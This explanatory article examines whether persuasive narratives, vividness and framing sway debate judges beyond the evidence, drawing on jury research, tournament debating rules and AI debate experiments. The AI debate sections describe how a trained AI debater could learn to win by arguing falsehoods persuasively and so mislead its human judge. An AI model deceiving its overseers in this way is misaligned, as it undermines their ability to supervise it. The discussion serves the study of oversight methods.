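# Whether debate judges are swayed by persuasive narratives over evidence

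## What debate judges decide, and how to tell whether a story swayed them

A debate judge hears opposing sides and decides which wins. The term covers jurors in criminal trials, adjudicators at university tournaments and volunteers in psychology experiments. Since 2018 it has also covered the people and language models that choose between the arguments of two AI systems. Debaters in all these settings try to win by telling stories, using striking images and speaking with great assurance. If these techniques help them win without improving the evidence, the verdict depends partly on something other than the evidence.

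Research on whether judges favor persuasive stories over evidence comes from jury trials, competitive debating and AI debate. These settings differ in who judges, what the judge can check and what makes a verdict correct. The last difference matters most, because nobody can say a judge was misled without some idea of what the right decision would have been.

### Who judges, and what counts as right

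A jury is a group of lay people, twelve in many criminal courts, who listen to witnesses and lawyers and then decide questions of fact. Jurors see only the evidence the court has admitted. They may not visit the scene on their own or look the defendant up online, and they can do little to check what an expert witness tells them. They must apply a standard of proof, which in a criminal trial is guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal can be correct when the evidence is weak even if the defendant committed the crime. Researchers usually can't know whether he did, so they rely largely on mock juries, in which participants read or watch a constructed case and the researcher can change one feature at a time.

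Truth matters much less in competitive debating. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two speakers debate a motion they first see fifteen minutes before the start, and a draw decides which teams must support it. An adjudicator who rewarded the true side, if there was one, would be rewarding teams for the side they were assigned. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), in an edition that dates back to the 2015 championships in Malaysia, teams win "by being persuasive" about what their side has to prove, within the rules. Judges should imagine being an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads the newspapers, has no specialist knowledge and is undecided. They rely on what the speakers present unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible, and they credit a plausible argument until another team rebuts it. A false but believable statistic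 therefore earns credit if no opponent challenges it. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and last updated it for the 2026 championships in Sofia, so the older wording shows the thinking behind the rules but may not match the current text.

The school-age equivalent, the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), similarly instructs judges to find the team that did most to persuade them "by reasoned argument". The Ronald Reagan Debate Series, however, has judges evaluate communication and civility and look for "use of stories or real-world examples", according to the Reagan Foundation's *Role of a Judge*. A debater who wins there with a well-told story has done what the organisers asked.

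AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the one "who said the most useful true thing". Developers would train the systems on these verdicts. In experiments, the researchers generally know the right answer and the judge does not, so a verdict counts as correct if it matches the known answer. Experiments differ in what the judge can check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023), debaters could quote evidence and judges could question them. The judges gave probabilities instead of only picking an answer, so they could report low confidence if they had learned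 little from a debate.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. If judges do no better with a debate than with a consultant, the opponent has not helped them. Some experiments also replace the human judge with a language model, called a model judge.

Because of these differences, findings about one kind of judge may not apply to another. A tournament adjudicator who credits a falsehood because nobody rebutted it has followed the rules, but a judge in an AI debate who does the same has made the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

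### What a story can prove

Suppose a restaurant burns down at night and the insurer refuses to pay. The owner blames old wiring, but the insurer says he set the fire himself. Six months before the fire, an electrician had noted a scorched junction box in the kitchen. The owner was three months behind on the rent and had recently raised his insurance cover.

Evidence is information, in any form, that makes a disputed claim more or less probable. The electrician's note and the unpaid rent are both evidence. A narrative is an account of particular people and events linked by cause, motive and time. For example, the owner falls behind on his rent, raises his insurance cover and sends the staff home early one Tuesday, and the kitchen catches fire an hour later.

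Vividness is how concrete, emotional or rich in imagery a message is, apart from what it proves. If the owner's lawyer describes a child's high chair melted to the floor, the image is vivid but doesn't show how the fire began. Metaphorical framing means describing an issue in terms of something else, which makes some conclusions seem more natural than others. If the owner's lawyer calls the wiring a time bomb, the fire seems bound to have happened even if nobody set it. If the insurer's lawyer calls the policy a lottery ticket, the judge starts to think about who stood to collect. A credibility cue is a feature such as confidence, detail, jargon or a cited authority that makes a claim seem reliable. The insurer's investigator gives such a cue by talking fluently about pyrolysis, whether or not it is relevant to the dispute.

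A story can itself contain evidence. The insurer's narrative includes the arrears, the raised cover and the early closing, each of which makes arson somewhat more probable. Their order matters too, because raising the cover before the money troubles began would look much more innocent than raising it afterwards. A judge who ignored the narrative would miss that timing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), a study of language models as decision-makers, makes the same point about loans, where an applicant's hardship story may hold real information about his finances. Even a credibility cue can be evidence, because a genuine qualification makes an expert more likely to be right.

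The narrative makes the facts seem to belong together. None of the listed facts directly shows that the owner set the fire. If hearing them as a story makes a judge more confident of arson than they justify, the extra confidence came from the presentation. So presentation sways a judge in the troubling sense only when it moves the verdict beyond what the information presented warrants.

Two sentences in the older WUDC manual show how fine the line can be. A speaker might warn of "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups", or warn that the policy will push some of the poorest and most neglected people in society into life-threatening poverty. The manual prefers the vivid sentence, arguing that the bland one fails to convey a real effect or why anyone should care about it. Elsewhere it tells judges to give little credit to appeals to emotion or authority "except where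 these have rational influence on an argument". This seems right as far as it goes, because stronger words help a judge who didn't grasp what deprivation meant to understand a point the bland sentence already made. But the vivid sentence also says that these people are neglected, and a judge swayed by that is responding to an additional claim.

### The fixed-evidence test

A single verdict does not reveal whether the telling did the work. A judge who sided with the insurer may have weighed the rent and the cover quite soberly, and he may be no authority on his own reasons. With enough judges, though, a researcher can find out by experiment. A fixed-evidence test keeps the evidence the same, changes only how one side presents it and measures the change in verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran something close to this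 with AI-written debates about detective stories, and the measure below is theirs. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Write a plain debate in which both sides draw on one set of facts and the researcher knows which side is correct.
2. Restyle side A's speeches and leave side B's alone. The new speeches may be more vivid or more confident, or may tell the facts as a story, but they may not add, drop or strengthen a fact.
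3. Return to the plain debate and restyle side B's speeches in the same manner, leaving side A's alone.
4. Give each version to a different, randomly chosen group of judges, and record what share of each group chooses side A.
5. Write one more version in which a fact changes enough that the verdict ought to change too, and see whether it does.

Take the restaurant again, and say that the wiring really did start the fire. Side A argues for the wiring and side B for arson. In an invented experiment, 62% of judges choose A when A has the restyled speeches, and 46% choose A when B has them. The shift toward the restyled side is half the difference:

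(62 − 46) ÷ 2 = 8 percentage points.

The difference is halved because it combines two changes between those versions, A losing the styling and B gaining it. Let *p* be the percentage who choose A in the plain debate. Restyling A's speeches raises A's share by 62 − *p* points, and restyling B's speeches raises B's share by *p* − 46 points. The average of the two gains is 8 points for any value of *p*.

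The plain debate is still worth running because the average doesn't show whether the styling helped one side more than the other. If *p* is 54, the styling helped each side by 8 points. If *p* is 60, it helped the wiring side by 2 points and the arson side, which is false, by 14.

Overall accuracy would not show this effect at all. Because A is correct, 62% of judges are right in one version and 46% in the other, which averages 54% if the groups are the same size. If the plain debate also produced 54%, a researcher who compared only these totals would report that styling made no difference, although it moved a net eight judges in every hundred toward the truth in one version and eight away from it in the other. In such an experiment, judges who always choose the restyled side, whatever the evidence, are right half the time, and so are judges who toss a coin. The shift is 50 points for the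 judges who follow the styling and zero for those who toss a coin.

Restyling only one side can lead to a different mistake. If the researcher had made only the wiring case more vivid, accuracy would have risen from 54% to 62%, and vivid speech would have seemed to help judges find the truth.

The version with changed facts is meant to identify judges who respond to nothing at all. Chun and Elkins used this kind of control when testing language models that decide applications under explicit rules. In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The rule requires a credit score of 680 and his is 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a harrowing account of housing insecurity and danger. Another adds a neutral passage, for instance about a botanical garden, whose length is within 10% of the hardship story's, so that length alone can't explain a difference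 in decisions. A further version raises the score to 700. If a model refuses with either added passage but approves at 700, it evidently responds to the facts in the file, and the story did not move it. If it also refused at 700, we couldn't tell whether it had disregarded only the story or the whole file.

In the restaurant case, the control might replace the electrician's note with one that found nothing wrong with the wiring. This would also give the researcher a scale for judging the effect of styling. An 8-point shift from styling is alarming if so important a fact moves the verdicts by only 10 points, but less so if it moves them by 40.

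A shift of zero can also mislead when some judges move toward the restyled side and an equal number move away. Chun and Elkins therefore also count how often the decision on the same case flips between versions. This is easy with a language model, which can start afresh each time, but much harder with people, who remember the case.

This test needs many judges. With 150 judges for each restyled version, the 95% margin of error on the invented result is 5 to 6 points either way, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. With 40 judges for each version, the margin is nearly 11 points, so the true shift could plausibly be zero. A tournament that wanted to test its own judges would probably have to combine results from several years.

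Keeping the evidence fixed is hard because vivid rewriting tends to add details, and a detail may be a fact. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one of the four restylings, the wordier one, includes an extra supporting reason by design. A shift in the judges' decisions also doesn't show which version they read correctly. The plain speeches may have been so dull that nobody noticed what the scorched junction box implied, and the restyled ones may have brought the judges closer to what the facts warrant. Comparing the separate gains for the correct and false sides helps here, because where the evidence favours the correct side, styling that only made the evidence easier to take in should help that side more.

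### Why AI debate depends on the answer

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their counting example shows why the claim might be true. Suppose a debater, Alice, gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of these two figures must be false. Her opponent, Bob, only has to point to a false one, and Alice must then defend it by splitting that half in the same way. After about twenty splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check even though he could never have counted all the primes himself.

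The judge in this argument is a fixed procedure, so wording cannot persuade it that 91 is prime. The experiment in the same paper also used a judge that wording could not sway, an image classifier. Two programs could see a handwritten digit and revealed it one pixel at a time to the classifier, which could not see it. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest side had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong answer would do. The gain is large, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel or tell the classifier a story.

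Under the rules proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, a debater can win by exposing just one of the opponent's points as misleading. They worried that a judge might still believe the opponent because another point was emotionally convincing. They also asked whether people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested that debate works above some level of judging ability, which humans may not reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that Irving and Amanda Askell returned to this threshold in 2019.

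In the original design, AI debaters may choose their answers, and may even choose the same one, whereas lawyers and tournament speakers must argue the side they are given. This was meant to ease the worry, since no debater has to lie. But it helps only if honesty wins, because training pushes debaters toward whatever persuades the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

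A shift of 8 points does not necessarily make the method unworkable, because the honest debater can use the same devices as the liar, and if they help both equally the gains cancel. The lopsided version of the restaurant case is more worrying. The true side wins 60% of the plain debates, and styling adds 2 points to its win rate and 14 to its opponent's. If both debaters use the styling and the effects add up, the true side's win rate falls to 48%, and a system in training would win slightly more often by arguing for the falsehood.

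## Judging between two complete stories

In the restaurant case, both sides can explain the fire from beginning to end, the insurer by arson and the owner by old wiring. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who began studying mock jurors around 1980, concluded that people build a story out of the evidence and pick the verdict that fits it best, a theory they called the story model. A judge could instead weigh the facts one at a time, but jurors seldom seem to do so.

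### From evidence to verdict

Trial evidence arrives in a poor order for working out what happened. Each witness knows only part of it, and lawyers may call witnesses in an order that doesn't follow the events. Often nobody saw the decisive moment, and the rules of evidence can exclude testimony about what people felt or intended. The meaning of each fact also depends on the others. For example, sending the staff home early looks ordinary until the judge hears that the kitchen caught fire an hour later.

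Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the juror's task into three stages. The juror first builds a story, partly from testimony and partly from what he knows about similar events. He expects a story to have certain parts: an event prompts a person to form a goal, the person acts on it, and the action has consequences. When a part is missing, the juror tends to notice the gap and fill it by inference. If no witness says why the owner raised his insurance cover, a juror who already suspects him will supply a reason.

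The juror must also learn what the possible verdicts mean. In a criminal trial, the judge explains the law near the end, and jurors have to absorb a set of abstract definitions all at once. They also bring their own ideas of what a crime looks like. Many people think of kidnapping as a stolen child and a ransom note, and Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, report lower conviction rates for kidnappings that don't fit this pattern.

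In the last stage, the juror matches the story to a verdict. If the defendant claims self-defence, the juror may have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape". If the story lacks something a guilty verdict requires, the juror should acquit.

These stages can overlap. Some mock jurors had to apply the rule that a person claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They imagined what the defendant might have done before the fight, decided that he should never have been there, and concluded that he had lost the right to defend himself. Hastie and Pennington describe this as a misreading of the law. The jurors misread it because they interpreted the rule through their story.

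Still, the first stage seems to account for most disagreements. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, studied people from jury pools who had each decided the same case. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts.

### What makes a story acceptable

Jurors may construct several stories, including one that neither side offered. Hastie and Pennington (1996) propose in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that jurors accept the story with the best coherence and coverage of the evidence, and that its uniqueness then affects how confident they are.

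Coverage is how much of the evidence a story accounts for. The arson story covers the unpaid rent, the raised insurance and the early closing, but not the scorched junction box. The wiring story covers the box but leaves the money troubles as a coincidence.

Coherence has three components. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes. It is plausible if it fits what the juror knows about how the world usually works, and complete if it has all its parts, including the motives that connect one event to the next. Completeness may put accidents at a disadvantage, because an arsonist's plan connects the events of the evening, while a fire that starts in a junction box has no motive behind it. Jurors like to find motives. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) asked students to think aloud about lawsuits against large companies.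 Among those who held the company liable, corporate greed was the most common link between events.

A story is unique if the juror sees no other coherent explanation. When he sees two, he should be less confident in either.

Because plausibility depends on experience, two conscientious jurors can hear the same evidence and accept different stories. In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted the former football player O.J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife and another man. Prosecutors told a single story with a timeline, in which Simpson left his houseguest at 9:36 p.m. and was back by 10:54. The defence offered several partial stories, including one in which a racist detective planted blood and another in which the police laboratory contaminated the samples. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African Americans found the planting story easier to construct and believe because they knew of many more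 cases of police misconduct. They call their account speculative, and they wrote it after the verdict with little information about the jurors. If they are right, it would be wrong to say that one group followed the evidence and the other followed a story, because knowing how often the police misbehave is relevant to judging whether they did so in this case.

Jurors also differ in how hard they look for a second story. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes a range from jurors who pick out evidence to build a single story and ignore what doesn't fit, to jurors who construct several stories and test each against the evidence and the alternatives. The single-story jurors chose more extreme verdicts and were very certain of them, so a judge may be confident only because he stopped looking for other stories early.

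### Changing the order and keeping the facts

None of this proves that stories cause verdicts. As Pennington and Hastie recognised, a juror could decide first and then make up a story to justify the decision.

They first tested whether people build stories without prompting. According to OnFiction, a website on the psychology of fiction, participants read 119 statements from a real case in which a man named Johnson had killed a man named Caldwell. They gave a verdict and then took a memory test they weren't expecting. Those who had voted guilty recognised more statements from the prosecution's story, but they also claimed to remember more statements that followed from that story and that nobody had made. People who had voted not guilty made the corresponding mistakes in favour of the defence. So a juror who fills a gap may later mistake his own inference for testimony. But the same result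 could occur if jurors decided first and invented the story afterwards.

For their next experiment, Pennington and Hastie therefore changed how easily jurors could build each story. They had 130 college students listen to a recorded summary of the Johnson case, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the events as they had happened, or in witness order, which followed the original trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. These are the percentages who chose murder:

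| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

This is close to the fixed-evidence test described for the restaurant case. Only the order of the statements changed, and the conviction rate rose from 31% when only the defence had story order to 78% when only the prosecution had it. Half the difference gives a shift of 23.5 percentage points toward the side whose evidence came as a story. If the four groups were about the same size, the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way, so the low end of the range is still more than 12 points.

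When both sides presented their evidence in the same order, conviction rates were similar whichever order they used. The advantage largely cancelled out, although groups this small could hide a considerable difference. The shift between 31% and 78% doesn't show which jurors came closest to the right verdict. But both groups heard the same facts, so at least one of those rates must be wrong as a response to them.

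Jurors who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other jurors, whichever verdict they chose. This does not quite fit the theory, which suggests that a second coherent story should make people less confident. Pennington and Hastie admit that they had not predicted this result, but take it as a sign that the strength of the rival story matters. It could equally mean that people feel surer when a case is easy to follow.

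In 1992 Pennington and Hastie reported three more experiments. In the first, making stories easier or harder to construct again changed verdicts, and it also changed how strongly evidence about a witness's credibility affected them. All the groups remembered the evidence equally well, so better recall can't explain the difference. The other two compared ways of asking for a judgement. Jurors who gave one judgement at the end behaved as the story model predicts. Those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence seemed to adjust their current opinion a little each time. A story's completeness mattered more in the conditions that encouraged people to build one.

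Lawyers can begin this process before any witness speaks. In an unpublished experiment that Hastie summarises, 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, and 40% when it previewed the defence's, a shift of 17.5 points on the same measure. He also argues that a weak defence story is worse than none because it makes the prosecution's look better. His figures support this only slightly. Between 48% and 54% convicted after a weak defence story, compared with 42% to 45% after none, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Hastie's later chapter, *What's the story?* (2008), cites other researchers' work for the same claim.

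### Later tests and real juries

Research on which side should speak first has given less consistent results. D. C. Pennington (a different Pennington) found in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that guilty verdicts were most common when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first. Several other researchers have found an advantage for whatever came last.

Qiao and Lagnado offered a possible reason for the disagreement in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025). Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from each side in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, whose murder convictions were quashed in 2003. Participants who gave a judgement after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order of the sides made no reliable difference for those who judged each side's evidence as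 a whole.

We would expect the second result if people who wait until the end build one explanation from everything they have heard. It doesn't contradict Pennington and Hastie, who rearranged the evidence within each side's case, and it doesn't show that judging the whole case at once is more accurate. Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then calculated what each person's answers implied about her guilt. Those who judged piece by piece generally stayed close to these figures. Those who judged whole sets, with the defence last, put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, when their own answers implied 63%. In a second study with 93 participants, the figures were 55% and 70%. Perhaps the defence evidence had given them a rival story that influenced them more than its separate pieces would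 have. A rule requiring people to judge item by item would remove one problem but seems likely to introduce another.

Most of these participants decided alone, while juries deliberate. Deliberation could increase the effect of story order. *Jury Decision Making*, by Bornstein and Greene, reports that the verdict most jurors favour at the start of deliberation becomes the jury's verdict in about 90% of trials. Suppose twelve jurors form their first opinions independently. If each has a 78% chance of favouring guilt, at least seven will do so about 97% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, at least seven will do so about 5% of the time. A jury that followed its first majority would therefore nearly always convict in the first case and rarely in the second.

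Bornstein and Greene conclude in their 2011 review that juries have good collective memories and mostly keep to the relevant evidence. The substantive evidence is also the strongest influence on verdicts. But deliberation seldom corrects misunderstandings of the judge's instructions, and it's not clear how often it exposes an unsupported link in a story that most jurors already accept. In recorded deliberations from civil cases, Hastie found the kind of reasoning the story model describes. That supports the model's account of how jurors think, but the study didn't vary the order of the evidence to test whether a group would resist its influence.

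The original findings have other limits. Hastie and Pennington had not studied cases that provoke strong emotion or prejudice, where stories might have a stronger or different effect. Not every juror used the full process, either. In Hastie's think-aloud study, 15 of 20 students relied mainly on a narrative and three worked through the legal requirements. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the instructions. Professional judges may do somewhat better, but Hastie and Pennington watched only four trial judges decide two of their cases, which is too few judges to settle the matter. Those judges also built stories, but they spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on how far each piece of evidence supported the conclusion.

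### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Suppose a story has five links, each 80% likely. Suppose too that the links are independent, so learning that one is true makes the others no more or less likely. The probability that the whole story is true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A plainer story with two independent links, each 60% likely, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is slightly more likely to be true than the longer story, although each of its links is weaker. Yet the longer story can easily feel more convincing. A judge who checks its links one by one finds nothing to object to, and the extra links may supply the motives that make a story complete.

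Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a related error in 1983, which they called the conjunction fallacy: judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because relations are suspended in every future where both events happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

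Preferring the five-link story to the two-link one is not strictly the conjunction fallacy, because neither story contains the other. But the same habit can produce both mistakes. People respond to how well the added detail explains things and overlook that it is one more thing that has to be true.

A longer story can still be better if evidence supports the added detail. If a witness produces a receipt showing that the owner bought petrol that afternoon, the arson story gains a link and arson becomes more likely. But the story gets longer without any new evidence when the insurer's lawyer merely imagines the purchase.

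A judge also has to choose a verdict, which may be right even if parts of the story behind it are wrong. Say he gives the insurer's full story a 33% chance of being true and the owner's 36%, which leaves 31% for everything else. Suppose 10 points of that 31 go to other versions of arson, such as one where the owner wanted to be rid of a business partner, and 2 points go to other wiring faults. Arson then totals 43% and faulty wiring 38%, both below 50%. Arson is the more probable verdict even though the insurer's full story is less probable than the owner's.

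### Is it a mistake to compare whole stories?

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American law professors, argue in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019) that legal proof works, and should work, by comparing how plausible each side's explanation is. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution needs a plausible explanation of guilt and must leave the defendant without a plausible explanation of innocence.

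This view is attractive partly because it avoids an awkward result in civil law. Suppose a claimant must prove two independent points, and each is 60% likely. If the court considers them separately, he wins because each is more likely than not, although there is only a 36% chance that both are true. If the court multiplies the probabilities, he loses, and claims become harder to win as the law divides them into more parts. Comparing the claimant's whole explanation with the defendant's makes the verdict depend less on how lawmakers happened to divide the claim.

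The multiplication above also assumed independent links, and links in real stories often depend on each other. A man desperate for money is more likely to have raised his insurance in order to claim on it. If he did that, he is more likely to have sent the staff home to empty the building. Take the five links again and leave each of them 80% likely on its own, but let each be 95% likely if the one before it is true. If only the link just before makes a difference, the whole story has a probability of

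0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65.

The story is now about twice as probable, so a judge who multiplied five separate figures of 0.8 would badly underestimate it. Dependence can also lower a story's probability. An owner careful enough to plan the fire for months is less likely to have left a petrol can by the door, so a story that includes both is less probable than the separate figures suggest.

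Coherence can also be good evidence, particularly when the sources are independent. Suppose a waiter says that the kitchen lights flickered in the week of the fire. There was an 80% chance he would say this if the wiring was failing, and a 10% chance if it wasn't, so his testimony favours failing wiring by 8 to 1. If an equally reliable delivery driver independently noticed the same thing, the two reports together favour it by 64 to 1. But if the driver is only repeating what the waiter told him, the ratio is still 8 to 1.

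The critics can reasonably reply that a lawyer's closing speech is usually coherent because one person arranged the parts to fit, and that a competent liar will do the same. The judge may also add some of the coherence himself before he compares the two stories. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), students rated a set of arguments in isolation, decided a complicated legal case in which those arguments conflicted, and then rated them again. The second time, they rated arguments for the side they had chosen as stronger and arguments against it as weaker, although nobody had given them new information about the arguments.

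The better of two stories can still be improbable. If one has a 33% chance of being true and the other 36%, a judge who picks the likelier one will still probably be wrong about what happened. The experiments on evidence order also show that people's sense of which story is better can change a great deal while the facts stay the same.

Allen and Pardo can answer that comparing whole stories is the right method, but people sometimes do it badly. This seems fair. The comparison helps a judge notice evidence that one side has left out, and it takes into account how facts bear on each other. But it is a much less reliable guide to how confident he should be, and to decide that he needs to look at the individual links in each story.

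### Finding the links that nobody has proved

Hastie and Pennington think that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the inferences between evidence and conclusion. They advise trial judges to instruct juries on both. A judge of any kind can apply the same advice by writing out each side's story as a list of short claims. Beside each claim he notes the evidence for it, whether he would expect the same evidence if the other story were true, and whether the verdict would survive without the claim. For the insurer's story, the list might look like this:

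| Link | Evidence for it | Would we expect this evidence if the wiring started the fire? | Does a finding of arson need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner was short of money | Three months of unpaid rent | Yes, if he was in debt anyway | No |
| He raised his cover in order to claim | The new policy shows the increase, but his purpose is an inference | Possibly, since people raise their cover for many reasons | No |
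| He sent the staff home to empty the building | They left early, but his reason is an inference | Possibly, if the evening was quiet | No |
| He, or someone acting for him, could get to the kitchen | No direct evidence | Nothing to compare | Yes |
| That person lit the fire | No direct evidence | Nothing to compare | Yes |

The best-supported links aren't essential to the verdict. They still matter because together they make the last link more likely, but the judge can now see that the case for arson rests on motive and timing. The owner's story has a similar gap. The electrician's note shows that the junction box was scorched six months earlier, but not that it was still faulty on the night of the fire or that the fire began there.

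It helps to make the list from notes taken during the hearing, since people remember inferences from their preferred story as if a witness had stated them. The judge should also list the evidence that a story leaves out. Then, starting with the first link, he can estimate how likely each one is if the earlier links are true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole story, even when the links depend on one another. The figures will be rough, but a judge who gets 30% for a story that had seemed almost certain has reason to re-examine it.

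If he can ask questions, he can use the list to choose them. In the restaurant case, he would want to know where the fire started and whether anyone had repaired the box. A juror may have no way to find out and would then have to rely on the burden of proof. Because the insurer alleges arson, it would normally have to prove it.

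## Weighing one vivid case against statistics

Some links in a story depend on how common something is. The owner's account of the fire is easier to believe if old wiring often burns restaurants down. His lawyer could quote fire-service figures, or he could describe a café two streets away that burned down because of a faulty junction box. The figures cover thousands of fires, but the single café fire is easier to picture.

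### Does vivid information persuade more?

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than its value as evidence justifies. Their idea of vividness included emotion, concrete imagery, and closeness to the audience in time, place or the senses. Such information holds people's attention and is easy to recall, so it should count for more in their decisions. An experiment that Eugene Borgida and Nisbett published in 1977 seemed to support this. *The narrative bias revisited* reports that a few brief personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average course ratings did.

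Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research in 1982 and found little support for the idea that vivid information is more persuasive. They called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). In 1988 Rebecca Collins and colleagues suggested that the effect might be an illusion. In their two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. Adjudicators in competitive debating have to imagine what would persuade an ordinary voter, so they may credit a vivid speech with an effect it doesn't have.

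Blondé and Girandola then carried out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. They measured effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically differ from the average. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Vivid messages had an advantage of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. Without the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

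Vividness probably helps a little on average, but the results varied enormously between experiments. In one with 171 students, Frey and Eagly found a concrete message less persuasive than an abstract one (*d* = −0.46), perhaps because the colourful details distracted people from the argument. In another, the vivid version had an advantage of 2.22, which seems too large to be an effect of style alone. That experiment compared stories with statistics, so the evidence differed as well as the style.

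The average may also be missing small experiments that went unpublished because their results were disappointing. The results that were included were skewed in the way such omissions would produce. A statistical test for this bias only narrowly missed significance, so Blondé and Girandola's conclusion that bias is unlikely seems optimistic.

### Absorbed in the story

A story might also persuade by keeping people from arguing back. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described a state they called transportation, in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images centre on the events of a story. People who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to think of objections, but a transported reader may not notice the attempt or may be too absorbed to object.

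Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure giving reasons and evidence. Immediately afterwards, stories had an advantage of 0.17 on attitudes and 0.16 on intentions. The difference on beliefs was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Stories absorbed people more than the other messages did, but this explained only about 0.01 of their 0.14 persuasive advantage. Only half the experiments measured absorption, and Oschatz and Marker advise caution about the result. Still, it gives little support to the idea that stories persuade better mainly because they absorb people.

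A debate should weaken this mechanism further. The judge knows that both speakers are trying to persuade him, and if he is too absorbed in a story to think of an objection, the opponent may raise it. This protection fails when the opponent responds with another moving story instead of examining the first.

### Why the reviews disagree

Several meta-analyses have compared stories and statistics directly. Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 15 studies and found statistics slightly more persuasive. The correlation between the type of evidence and how much people were persuaded was *r* = .101. This equals a *d* of about 0.2, since *r* is about half of *d* when effects are small.

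Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Oschatz and Marker found stories ahead on attitudes, but they compared stories with explanatory messages of many kinds rather than with statistics specifically. They may both be right, since a story could easily be more persuasive than an ordinary brochure but less persuasive than good statistics. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 earlier reviews and similarly found that stories did better than other kinds of message, but that the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics.

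The reviews' findings are more consistent for intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics influenced attitudes only under some conditions, and more strongly when the figures were local. Zebregs and colleagues suggest that intentions, like responses to stories, depend more on feeling, while beliefs and attitudes depend more on thought.

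Emotion may also explain why the same kind of evidence is persuasive on some topics but not others. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, examined 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence when emotional engagement was high, for instance when the threat was severe, the subject was health or the outcome affected the participants. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low.

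*Involved but Inaccurate*, an earlier working paper by Freling, Saini and Yang, argues that higher stakes lead people to turn to the better evidence only if the stakes don't make them feel vulnerable. A person who feels at risk sees the danger as close and concrete, and an anecdote is close and concrete too. In one of their experiments, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer ratings favoured one policy and a colleague's experience favoured the other. Greater involvement reduced people's reliance on the colleague's story in some conditions, but increased it when the involvement came from feeling vulnerable.

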